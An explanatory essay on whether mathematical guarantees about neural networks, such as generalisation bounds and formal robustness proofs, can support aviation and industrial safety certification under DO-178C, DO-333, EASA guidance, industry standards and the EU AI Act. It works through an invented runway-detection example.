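# Theoretical guarantees for deep learning as a basis for safety certification

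## Certification, deep learning and the parts of a guarantee

Safety certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated safety requirements. Airliners need certification before they may carry passengers, and many medical devices and railway systems need it before they enter service. Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect data and use an optimisation procedure to set the numbers inside a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers. Deep learning is difficult to certify because certifiers normally rely on established results, and the use of deep learning is far ahead of anyone's understanding of it.

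The mathematics of neural networks provides guarantees, which are statements proved to hold whenever their listed assumptions hold. Whether a guarantee can support a certification depends on exactly what it covers and whether its assumptions are true of the product.

### What a certifier decides

A certifier judges whether the applicant, usually the manufacturer, has shown that a product meets each requirement on a list, not whether the product is safe in an unqualified sense. Some requirements are numerical limits on how often a failure may occur. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed this approach when manufacturers first proposed neural networks for small aeroplanes. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for a technology that existing rules did not fully cover, requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every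 applicable objective in the agency's guidance. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

The burden of proof lies with the applicant, who may gather the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Good trial results help only if someone can say which requirement they support and how strongly.

### Written software and trained networks

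With hand-written software, a chain of documents makes that connection. Engineers write requirements, then turn them into a design and the design into code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires traceability in both directions, so that an inspector can get from a requirement to the code that implements it, and from a piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. For example, if the software must give a warning below a certain airspeed, the inspector can find the line of code that compares the airspeed with that number.

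A neural network also has code, but the code is mostly generic arithmetic. Its parameters (also called weights) determine whether it detects runways or tumours. There are often millions of them, nobody chose them by hand, and no one can trace an individual parameter to the requirement it implements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes this gap as a missing layer of low-level design between the requirements document and the weights. The industry committee behind SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an aviation standard then in draft, came to the same view. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) goes further and calls the older, requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying such systems.

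*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also treats networks as non-deterministic, which is too loose. Developers of safety-related systems usually freeze the parameters before release, and a frozen network can return the same output for the same input every time. The randomness is mostly in training, where a second run on the same data may well produce a different network. The harder problem is that nobody has written down the right output for every possible image or can read the network's behaviour from its weights. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that developers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the domain in full, so more diligent engineers would not be able to supply the missing description.

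*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes how deep learning undermines the usual ways of checking software. Checking every execution path becomes infeasible because a network has so many interacting intermediate values. Those values also have no names. Ordinary code might hold a variable for an aircraft's sideways offset, which a reviewer can check against geometry, but a network has no such labelled variable. Mathematical proof is hardly more feasible, since training searches a complicated landscape of possible parameters with a partly random outcome, and theorems about reaching the best solution generally do not apply.

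That leaves testing, which DO-178C does not accept as sufficient even for ordinary software. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* why this objection is stronger for neural networks. One network may locate runways by their edges and markings, while another may rely partly on haze and colour grading that happened to accompany the right answers in its data. Both could score equally well on a test set and then behave quite differently in new conditions.

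### The running example

The following sections apply every kind of guarantee to the same test case, which is invented, as are its numbers. A camera on an aircraft takes pictures, and a network reports whether each one shows a runway. The requirement is at most one wrong answer in 10,000 images, and missing a runway counts the same as reporting one that isn't there. The developer has 1,000,000 labelled images for training and another 30,000 held out. The finished network makes no errors on either set.

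Training means adjusting the parameters until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The *training error* is the share of training images that the finished network gets wrong, here zero. The requirement concerns a different quantity, the *true error*, which is the probability of a wrong answer on a new image from the same source. Write f for the network, x for an image, y for the correct answer and D for the source of images:

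true error of f = P( f(x) ≠ y ), for (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody can observe this number directly, because D contains far more images than anyone will ever label. The training error is a poor estimate of it, because a program that stored the million training images with their labels would also have a training error of zero but would be useless on new images.

Developers therefore keep some labelled data, the *held-out test set*, out of training and model selection and use it only to estimate error. If a team trains fifty networks and keeps whichever scores best on the 30,000 images, that score will tend to overstate how good the chosen network is. For this reason, developers often set aside a further portion, the validation data, for checks during training. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK nuclear regulator,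 separates validation data from the completely independent test data used to assess performance.

Estimates from a test set usually assume that the images are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning drawn separately from one unchanging source. The example makes this assumption for all the developer's images, but real data fit it less well. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) assembled a public dataset for much the same task, with about 110,000 synthetic images of runway approaches from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. They put half the airports in the training set and half in the test set, so that no runway in the test set had appeared in training. But the plan called for 30 pictures of every runway from each image source, and 30 pictures of the same runway give a tester less information than 30 pictures of different runways would.

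The assumption that data are identically distributed can also fail. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on images from the X-Plane simulator. It did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from every other source, although the task was the same. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to compute a guarantee and the data encountered in use. Dario and colleagues distinguish shifts in appearance, such as new lighting or a new sensor, from shifts in content, such as a kind of object that the training data never contained. A developer who trains a detector on simulated images and flies it with a real camera should expect at least a shift in appearance.

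### Five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has five parts: the object it is about, the property claimed for that object, the range of inputs covered, the level of confidence, and the assumptions. Two claims that sound alike can differ in all five.

**The object** is either one trained network or a method of training networks. The glossary in EASA (2024), a concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications, has separate entries for the stability of each. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data barely change the network it produces. A network f is stable if small changes to its input barely change its output, which EASA writes as

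‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

where x and x′ are two inputs and δ and ε are small positive numbers. Neither stability implies the other. An algorithm that returned the same fragile network whatever data it received would be perfectly stable as an algorithm. The distinction matters because an aircraft carries one particular network. A theorem that 99 training runs in 100 give an acceptable network leaves open whether this is the hundredth.

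Some theorems get around this by covering every network that the method could have produced. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) gives the typical form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a true error no larger than its training error plus a term that depends on the complexity of the class. (This δ is a probability, not the distance above.) The bound is useful only if the added term is small.

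**The property** is what is guaranteed about the network's answers. The obvious property to prove is correctness, but many proofs establish only that an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A network that answered "no runway" to every input would pass that check. Kaindl and Kramer complain that two well-known works presented as safety verification actually verified this kind of robustness. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a safe landing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that other steps in a full landing system depend on the detection, and that a detection error can propagate and compromise the whole guidance system.

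**The range** of a guarantee is either every input in a stated set or an average over a distribution. An average depends on how often each situation occurs. A system's operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which it is meant to work, and EASA wants the ODD to include the distribution of the operating parameters as well as their limits. Bougacha and colleagues sampled sideways positions uniformly across a cone of ±3 degrees, so their test scores count approaches near the edge of the cone as heavily as approaches down the middle, even though real pilots aim for the middle.

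Suppose the network in the running example errs on one image in 1,000 from the outer tenth of the cone and never errs elsewhere. Under uniform sampling, its true error is one in 10,000, which just meets the requirement. At an airport where crosswinds put half of all images in that outer tenth, the same network errs five times in 10,000 and fails the requirement while staying within its permitted limits. A guarantee for every input does not depend on how often each input occurs, but it does need a set of inputs that someone can define mathematically, which rules out "all images with a runway in them".

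**The confidence** applies when a guarantee is based on a sample. A claim that the true error is below some limit "with 95% confidence" means that if the developer repeated the test many times with fresh images, the method would give a true statement in at least 95% of the repetitions. This figure is separate from the chance that the network is right about the next image, though the two are easy to confuse. A mathematical proof about every input in a set involves no sampling, so it needs no confidence figure, but the software that produced the proof may have bugs.

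**The assumptions** are everything that must be true for the rest of the guarantee to follow. Some are statistical, like the i.i.d. assumption, and others are more ordinary, like the labels being right. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect network would show about 30 apparent errors on the 30,000 held-out images, ten times what the requirement allows. The installed network must also be the one that the developer analysed. EASA distinguishes the *trained model* from the *inference model*, the version adapted to run on the target hardware, and a result about the trained model does not automatically apply to the inference model.

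The table compares two claims that a manufacturer might make about the runway network.

| Part | "99.9% accurate" | "Never wrong within this region" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Normally one trained network | One trained network; a retrained one needs a new proof |
| Property | The answer is correct | The answer is correct, which usually means that it matches a known correct answer throughout the region |
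| Range | An average over images from one source | Every input in the region, however rare |
| Confidence | Needs a figure, because it rests on a sample | Needs none, if the proof is sound |
| Assumptions | Independent test images from the same source as the images in use; correct labels | One correct answer for the whole region; a mathematical model that matches the installed network |

Neither claim implies the other. A network that is 99.9% accurate could be wrong about every image of one small airport, if that airport accounts for at most one image in 1,000. A network could also be right about every image within a region, such as all slightly brighter or darker versions of a given photograph, and wrong about most images outside it. An accuracy of 99.9% also allows ten times too many errors for the running example, which needs 99.99%.

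The same five questions apply to the example's requirement. Its object is the one network that flies, its property is a correct yes or no, and its range is an average over the images the camera will take in service. It specifies no confidence level, so the applicant and the certifier have to agree on one before any test result can count as a pass. The most important assumption is that the images in service come from the same source as the 30,000 held-out images. If they do, a network exactly at the permitted error rate would make three errors on the held-out set on average, whereas this network made none.

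## What safety regimes accept as established

A certifier who receives error-free results on 30,000 images, and a theorem about what those results imply, must still decide whether to accept that kind of evidence. Certifiers rarely judge the science themselves. They look for signs that others have settled it, which a method can acquire in four ways: through a consensus standard, an accepted means of compliance, the qualification of a tool or analysis, or a special condition for a novel technology.

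### Four routes into certification

Safety regimes accept most methods through a consensus standard, a document agreed by a committee of manufacturers, authorities and researchers. The committee looks for broad agreement and some record of use, and does not rederive the mathematics. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, also grade their documents by how settled the subject is. They publish a technical report when they have only information to offer, a technical specification when the field is still developing, and an International Standard when members agree on firm requirements. Agreement takes time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, aviation's machine-learning standard. Agreement also depends on who takes part, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards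 for AI* (2026) addresses the difficulty outsiders have in seeing how the committees reach their decisions.

A standard has little legal force until an authority recognizes it. An *accepted means of compliance* is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA accept DO-178C as one, through AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D. Applicants may propose another method, but they have to persuade the authority that it is as good. The European Union has a similar arrangement for many ordinary products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks the substance of each AI standard against the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Only the citation gives a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume a product that follows the standard meets the matching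 legal requirement.

Some evidence is produced by software, such as a program that proves a property of flight code. A bug in that program could hide a bug in the aircraft, so the applicant may have to *qualify* the tool by showing that it works dependably. DO-330 is the guidance for this, and AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* notes that other industries can use it too. The evidence of maturity here concerns the tool itself, and for a mathematical tool it includes a reason to believe the underlying method. Qualification can be an obstacle even when the theory is old. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, such tools had rarely been qualified before a 2014 to 2016 study, in which contractors simulated the process for two of them and examined soundness problems in three categories of tool.

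Finally, an authority can write a special condition, as EASA did for neural networks. The condition should provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. This route requires the least agreement in advance and puts the most work on the applicant, who has to justify each method for that product.

Safety regimes can take a long time to accept a good result, as the history of formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) shows. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, mentioned them in 1992 as a possible alternative. Military Embedded Systems reports that in 2002 Airbus proved some low-level requirements of the A380's software instead of testing the code units. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), Brown, Delseny and colleagues judged many of the techniques mature enough for routine use. RTCA published its *Formal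 Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, known as DO-333, in 2011. Since then, NASA says, applicants have been able to claim credit for formal methods without defending them as an alternative. Most of what changed over those nineteen years was tools and industrial experience. Neural network theory, much of which is far newer than formal methods, would probably need the same things.

### Failure targets and assurance levels

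Aviation authorities limit how often a failure may occur based on how severe its effects would be. The table gives the usual limits for large aeroplanes and the software *assurance level* normally assigned to each. The assurance level sets how much evidence the applicant must produce. The last column concerns *structural coverage*, a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

| Worst effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
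|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No structural target |
| None | No limit | E | No structural target |

No feasible test campaign can directly demonstrate a rate of one in a billion. The running example has a more basic difficulty, because its requirement counts errors per image while these limits count failures per flight hour. Suppose each flight lasts an hour and the camera takes ten pictures a second during the last minute. At the permitted error rate, the network would give 600 × 1/10,000 = 0.06 wrong answers per flight on average, which is sixty times the limit for even a minor failure. At that rate, the system can meet the limit only if a single wrong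 answer does not count as a system failure.

The designer might therefore let the system act only after three identical answers in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of three consecutive wrong answers would be one in a trillion at any given starting point, or about six in ten billion per flight across the 598 possible starting points, which is inside the catastrophic limit. But consecutive pictures of a runway are nearly identical, and a network that gets one wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too, so the calculation is worthless without evidence about how errors cluster.

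Engineers do not calculate a failure probability for conventional software, because software doesn't wear out and a bug is a design error that appears whenever its triggering conditions arise. DO-178C states that meeting the objectives of a level does not give the software a failure rate. Numerical targets apply to the system, where engineers can use data on how often hardware breaks, and the assurance level determines how carefully engineers must develop the software. A neural network resembles a mechanical part in that its developer expects an error rate above zero, but its errors recur whenever the same input does, as bugs do. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to apply a numerical target, an assurance level, or both.

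So far, the lower assurance levels look more attainable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, including runway sign classification. It also cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level. A runway detector that could contribute to a fatal landing would be level A or B unless another part of the system caught its mistakes.

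### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C mainly requires a documented process and tests. It sets objectives for the output of each stage of development and leaves the applicant some freedom in how to meet them. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists the objectives for high-level requirements. For example, these requirements must comply with the system requirements, be traceable to them, and be accurate, consistent and verifiable. Similar objectives apply to the detailed design and the source code, and engineers test the final program against both the high-level and low-level requirements.

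Coverage analysis checks whether the testing was thorough enough. Engineers first confirm that every requirement has test cases, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. As Brown and colleagues explain, unexercised code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

As the previous section described, traceability breaks down at a network's weights. Structural coverage, however, becomes very easy to achieve. The code that runs a simple network repeatedly multiplies numbers, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. Processing one photograph will run practically every line. It will also exercise both outcomes of the main decision in the code, because some of the millions of intermediate results will be negative and others positive. The applicant could therefore report nearly full coverage from one image while learning almost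 nothing about whether the network recognises runways.

Requirements must also be verifiable, which is difficult for neural networks. An engineer can check "warn below 120 knots" with a handful of test cases that either pass or fail. A single test case can't show whether a network meets "at most one wrong answer in 10,000 images", because the requirement allows an occasional wrong answer and one right answer doesn't establish it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes early EASA work on neural networks that described the link between requirements and implementation as statistical. DO-178C has no objective for sampling images or setting a confidence level, and EASA's machine-learning guidance is meant to fill that gap.

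Much of DO-178C still applies to neural networks. The generic arithmetic is ordinary code that engineers can review and trace. Version control works as well for weights as for code. Timing may even be easier to bound than usual, since a simple network performs the same operations for every image.

### What DO-333 asks of a proof

DO-333 gives theorems a formal role in aviation software certification. The applicant may replace some reviews and tests with a *formal analysis*, a mathematical analysis of a precisely defined model of the software. According to Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, the underlying test is whether the formal approach is "at least as good as" a conventional one.

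The analysis must be *sound*, meaning that it never declares a false claim to be true. A sound tool may fail to reach an answer, or reject software that is actually fine. These failures cost money, whereas an unsound tool could approve a dangerous program. The draft guidance that Brown and colleagues describe required applicants to justify three things about any formal analysis:

- its notation has an exact mathematical meaning;
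- its method is sound;
- its assumptions are true, including those about the target computer and the limits on the data.

An otherwise perfect proof about a network could fail because of its assumptions. For instance, a proof that treats arithmetic as exact needs an argument about rounding on the flight computer. The applicant also has to show that the mathematical statement matches the original written requirement, and that a property of the source code still holds in the installed program. Even with all this shown, Brown and colleagues expected testing of the final program to remain mandatory.

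These requirements do not rule out neural networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues verified a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, against exact safety properties. The network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write down conditions like "the other aircraft is far away". There is no comparable formula for conditions on images, such as "this picture contains a runway".

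The draft guidance turned that difference into a serious obstacle. Structural coverage makes little sense for a proof, which already considers every case, so the draft replaced it with other objectives. One was a complete set of requirements, specifying an output for every input condition. Applicants who could not show this had to go back to structural coverage. The runway network has no complete set of requirements, so the applicant would fail that objective and then pass structural coverage, which provides almost no information about the network.

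Another objective was to find unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs, such as a network's reliance on haze. An analysis of information flow could not identify that reliance, because almost every pixel influences an image network's output and no requirement specifies which pixels should.

### Industry and road vehicles

Other industries ask for different mixtures of evidence. None of the documents below makes a theorem about a network a general condition of approval.

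| Document | Main demand | Possible use for a theorem |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (industrial safety systems) | Documented process, plus failure rates for hardware | Formal proof is one of its recommended software techniques |
| ISO 26262 (faults in vehicle electronics) | Documented process and tests, plus failure rates for hardware | Formal verification is one of several techniques |
| ISO 21448 (unsafe vehicle behaviour without a fault) | Test results and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Support for the analysis |
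| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Documented process and a safety argument | Evidence within the argument |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | An argument, in the form of a safety case | Evidence for a claim, if the case also defends the assumptions |

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which several industries derived their own. It defines four safety integrity levels, and the strictest allows a function in continuous use fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, as in aviation, the standard lists techniques to follow, which become more demanding at higher levels. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest level. That advice predates modern deep learning and offers little guidance on systems that interpret camera images.

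The newer work on AI has not yet produced firm requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The runway network could fit either of the first two categories, depending on whether something simpler can override it. The safety demands on the network would differ greatly between the two.

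TS 22440 is to follow with more detailed guidance. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers methods and architectures as well as risks. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of its worked examples in April 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed the series as still in development and ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, as published. So there is a standard vocabulary for robustness, but not yet a settled standard on how much robustness a safety function needs.

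Road vehicle standards distinguish between faults and insufficiencies. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a coding error. ISO 21448 covers hazards from insufficiencies, such as a network missing a pedestrian even though every component works as designed. It directs developers to look for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour and to reduce the chance that unknown ones remain. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both approaches to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard.

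UL 4600 is the standard most open to theoretical guarantees. It requires the developer to present a safety case but sets no minimum accuracy. The developer could include a bound on the true error in that safety case without prior approval of the method. The assessor would then have to judge whether the bound's assumptions hold on the road, which many assessors are not trained to do.

### The EU AI Act and the state of the art

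The EU AI Act applies its strictest product requirements to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not specify an error rate or define robustness mathematically. Legal scholar Finck (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, and identifies legal shortcomings in both requirements.

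Article 15 would not apply directly to the runway network. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that the Commission is to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes civil aviation rules, without interfering with aviation's certification system. The Omnibus also moves machinery towards separate rules, which are to reproduce the relevant requirements by August 2028. Medical device makers, by contrast, may have to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law.

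The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the supporting standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A model lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new certification as long as its design does not change. Whether retraining counts as a significant design change could matter a great deal to a manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration handles a similar difficulty by authorising change plans in advance.

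The standards were originally due in April 2025, but in 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research service, was already reporting that committees were struggling to agree on the scope of the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first result, a standard that specifies a quality management system. The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it will be presumed to conform to Article 17. That article covers how a company organises and documents its work, so a company could comply with it fully even if its network were inaccurate.

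Standards for accuracy and robustness are much further behind. In May 2025, DIN, the German standards body, had a single project for both, listed as Part 2 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its register now has a separate project for each, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. Portail Qualité also lists a draft on evaluating computer vision systems, which would be the closest match to a camera that detects runways.

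Until those standards arrive, the meaning of "appropriate" has to come from other sources, such as Article 8 of the Act, which says that compliance must take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. EU medical device law uses the same phrase. A common definition in standards work ties the state of the art to consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and "consolidated" probably excludes a theorem that one research group published last month. The state of the art also changes over time. Omitting a robustness test may be within normal practice today but could count as a failing once most competitors run the test.

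A provider can follow the state of the art and still show almost nothing about safety, for example when the best available method gives a bound of 40% on a network's error. The Omnibus handles this better in its separate ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without consent. Under its recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An assessor of accuracy under Article 15 could sensibly ask for both as well, but would have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

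## How aviation rules turned learning theory into requirements

The EU AI Act does not define "appropriate" accuracy. EASA is more specific in its aviation guidance, where it asks applicants for a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit, with stated confidence, on a model's error on new data from the same source. EASA adopted this requirement even though its early research had found the available bounds too loose for large neural networks.

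### The Daedalean studies

The requirement grew out of a ten-month project that EASA began in July 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software based on neural networks. They studied a landing guidance system much like the running example and published their report in March 2020. A follow-up project, which ended in May 2021, studied a network that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up and summarises the earlier work. Daedalean wanted to sell such systems, so it stood to profit from a workable route to approval.

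The main product of the 2020 study was a W-shaped development process. Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. The W adds a second V for the steps machine learning requires. Developers prepare the data, plan the training, train the network and evaluate it on the test set. Then they convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, verify it again there, and have the data and the learning process checked independently.

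A network's weights cannot be traced to requirements, so the process needs generalisation bounds to connect the developer's results with performance in service. Statistical learning theory has produced theorems of roughly this kind.

The 2021 study dealt with two ways such a guarantee can stop holding after it has been proved. Converting the network to run on flight hardware may change its behaviour, and the images it receives in service may not fit the distribution identified during development. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check for this second problem, known as distribution shift. They also corrected a misleading passage in the 2020 report that had not clearly distinguished validation from testing.

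EASA turned this research into a concept paper, which it opened for consultation in April 2021 and published that December. Issue 02 followed in March 2024. A concept paper is not legally binding, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to an individual project, as it did through the 2022 special condition on neural networks.

### What LM-04 and LM-14 require

Objective LM-04 of Issue 02 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA defines the *generalisation gap* as the difference between a network's training error and its true error, and gives the usual form of a bound on it:

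P( gap < ε ) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will accept, and δ is the probability, over possible training sets of a fixed size, that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, more than 95 in 100 such training sets would produce a network whose gap is below ε. Like other guarantees about a training method, this one does not show whether the installed network is one of the exceptions.

LM-04 requires a numerical bound but sets no maximum for it. Citing the 2020 Daedalean study, EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA leaves open the possibility that sharper bounds will become available. For now, it allows applicants to compute bounds during testing that do not depend on the model's complexity, but these require a large test set in addition to the training data.

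Objective LM-14 then requires the applicant to verify the anticipated bounds using the test set. This is a reasonable check on a tight bound. If the bound on the true error is 0.1% and the network gets 2% of the test images wrong, either an assumption was false or the developer was very unlucky. But almost any test result is consistent with a true error of at most 80%, so a bound that loose passes automatically.

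If the applicant uses the fallback and computes the bound from the test set, checking it against the same test set adds no information. The developer of the runway network could instead use half of the 30,000 held-out images for the bound and half for the check. But at 95% confidence, 15,000 images without an error only support a limit of about one error in 5,000, twice what the requirement allows. All 30,000 without an error are just enough to support the required one in 10,000. Issue 02 does not resolve this conflict between the two objectives.

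### Data, stability and robustness

All of these bounds depend on the data, and EASA treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for deriving them. Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain, and representative if the developer sampled them independently from the right distribution.

One method in the guidance for checking completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the runway system's ODD has eight parameters, such as distance, height and visibility, and the developer divides each into ten intervals. That makes 100 million boxes, so the million training images can fall in at most 1% of them.

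EASA asks for less in testing, where Objective LM-16 requires the performance evaluation to cover all *pairs* of ODD parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs with 100 combinations each, and 30,000 evenly spread test images would put about 300 in every combination. A test set like this is achievable, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach. The parameters also leave out much of what is in a picture, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background.

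Three further objectives cover stability and robustness:

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Example for the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Retraining with some images replaced, some labels wrong or a different random start |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained network throughout the ODD | Adding camera noise to ordinary and extreme approaches |
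| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained network in adverse conditions | Fog, snow, images unlike the training data, and images altered to mislead the network |

LM-11 supplies some of the evidence that a bound on the training method leaves out. If twenty training runs with slightly different data produce networks that behave almost identically, there is less reason to worry that the installed one is an unlucky exception, although all twenty could still share a fault.

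For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods a promising means of compliance but notes that current ones appear limited to local evaluations. A local evaluation proves something about how the network behaves under small changes to one image. It cannot establish that the network recognises runways in fog, because no small, mathematically defined change turns a clear picture into every possible foggy one.

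EASA also suggests using optimisation software to search for images that fool the network, then adding them to the training data. This may well improve robustness, but it produces a new network, so the developer has to repeat the verification and may need a fresh test set, since the old one has influenced the design.

The guidance extends these demands to the converted network. Objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the network's defined properties, and EASA expects this to need specific methods, such as formal methods. This is probably easier to verify formally than LM-13, because comparing two nearly identical networks does not require a mathematical description of a runway.

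### What the MLEAP project found

Issue 02 repeatedly defers details to the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), a two-year, EU-funded study to identify concrete means of compliance for this part of the guidance. EASA managed the project, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They delivered the final report in May 2024, two months after EASA published Issue 02.

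*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, used three test cases: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and replacing the lookup tables of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system with a network. *MLEAP* reports that some generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, but that they were inconclusive for deep networks. Different bounds also behaved differently depending on the network's architecture. Some measures based on the size of the weights were negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who used one of them to choose between networks could choose the worse one.

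Even the positive result calls for some caution, because the project's target for detecting damage was 95% accuracy, which allows 500 times as many errors as the runway requirement. A bound could be precise enough to be useful at that level but too imprecise to verify an error rate of one in 10,000. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of possible answers for each input, with the right answer included at a chosen rate.

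The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of the data, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. All the methods gave fuzzy information that experts had to interpret. This is a serious limitation for LM-04, because the theorem assumes that the data come from the right source. Even when a bound is given to three decimal places, its main assumption may rest on expert judgement.

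On robustness, the team found that developers can usually verify only local properties, except for some systems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu but not the runway network. They judged formal methods suitable for checking the stability of a trained network, but not of a training algorithm, which is probably too large to analyse. LM-11 therefore needs statistics from repeated training.

The ISO/IEC standards generally use "robustness" for performance under both ordinary and adverse changes, while EASA uses "stability" for ordinary changes and "robustness" for adverse ones. An applicant therefore cannot assume that an ISO robustness test satisfies both LM-12 and LM-13.

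### Could theory alone satisfy the requirement?

Suppose the developer of the runway network tries to meet LM-04 without using the held-out images. EASA gives an example of a bound that needs only the training data. It limits the gap to

√( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training images and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the family of networks can fit. The developer has N = 1,000,000 and chooses δ = 0.05. A VC dimension of 1,000,000 would be modest for a network with millions of parameters.

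With these values the formula gives 0.83. The training error is zero, so the developer can guarantee a true error of at most 83%, which is worse than flipping a coin. Even with a VC dimension of only 1,000, the limit would be about 9%, or 900 times too high. Reducing the gap to one in 10,000 for the larger network would take about two quadrillion images. A camera taking ten pictures a second would need seven million years to collect them, and even then consecutive pictures would not be independent.

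This formula is rather crude because it doesn't use the fact that the network made no training errors. Better versions exist for that case, but they also depend on d, so they too are useless when the VC dimension is as large as the number of images. More recent bounds avoid the VC dimension, but MLEAP reviewed the newer literature and still had no conclusive result for deep networks.

On a literal reading, the applicant has complied with LM-04, since 83% is a quantifiable bound. The bound would also pass LM-14. But the applicant must use the network's performance in the system's safety assessment, where an error rate of 83% would rule out any useful function. An applicant with a large network can therefore satisfy the objective's wording with theory alone, but meeting its purpose requires a number from held-out data.

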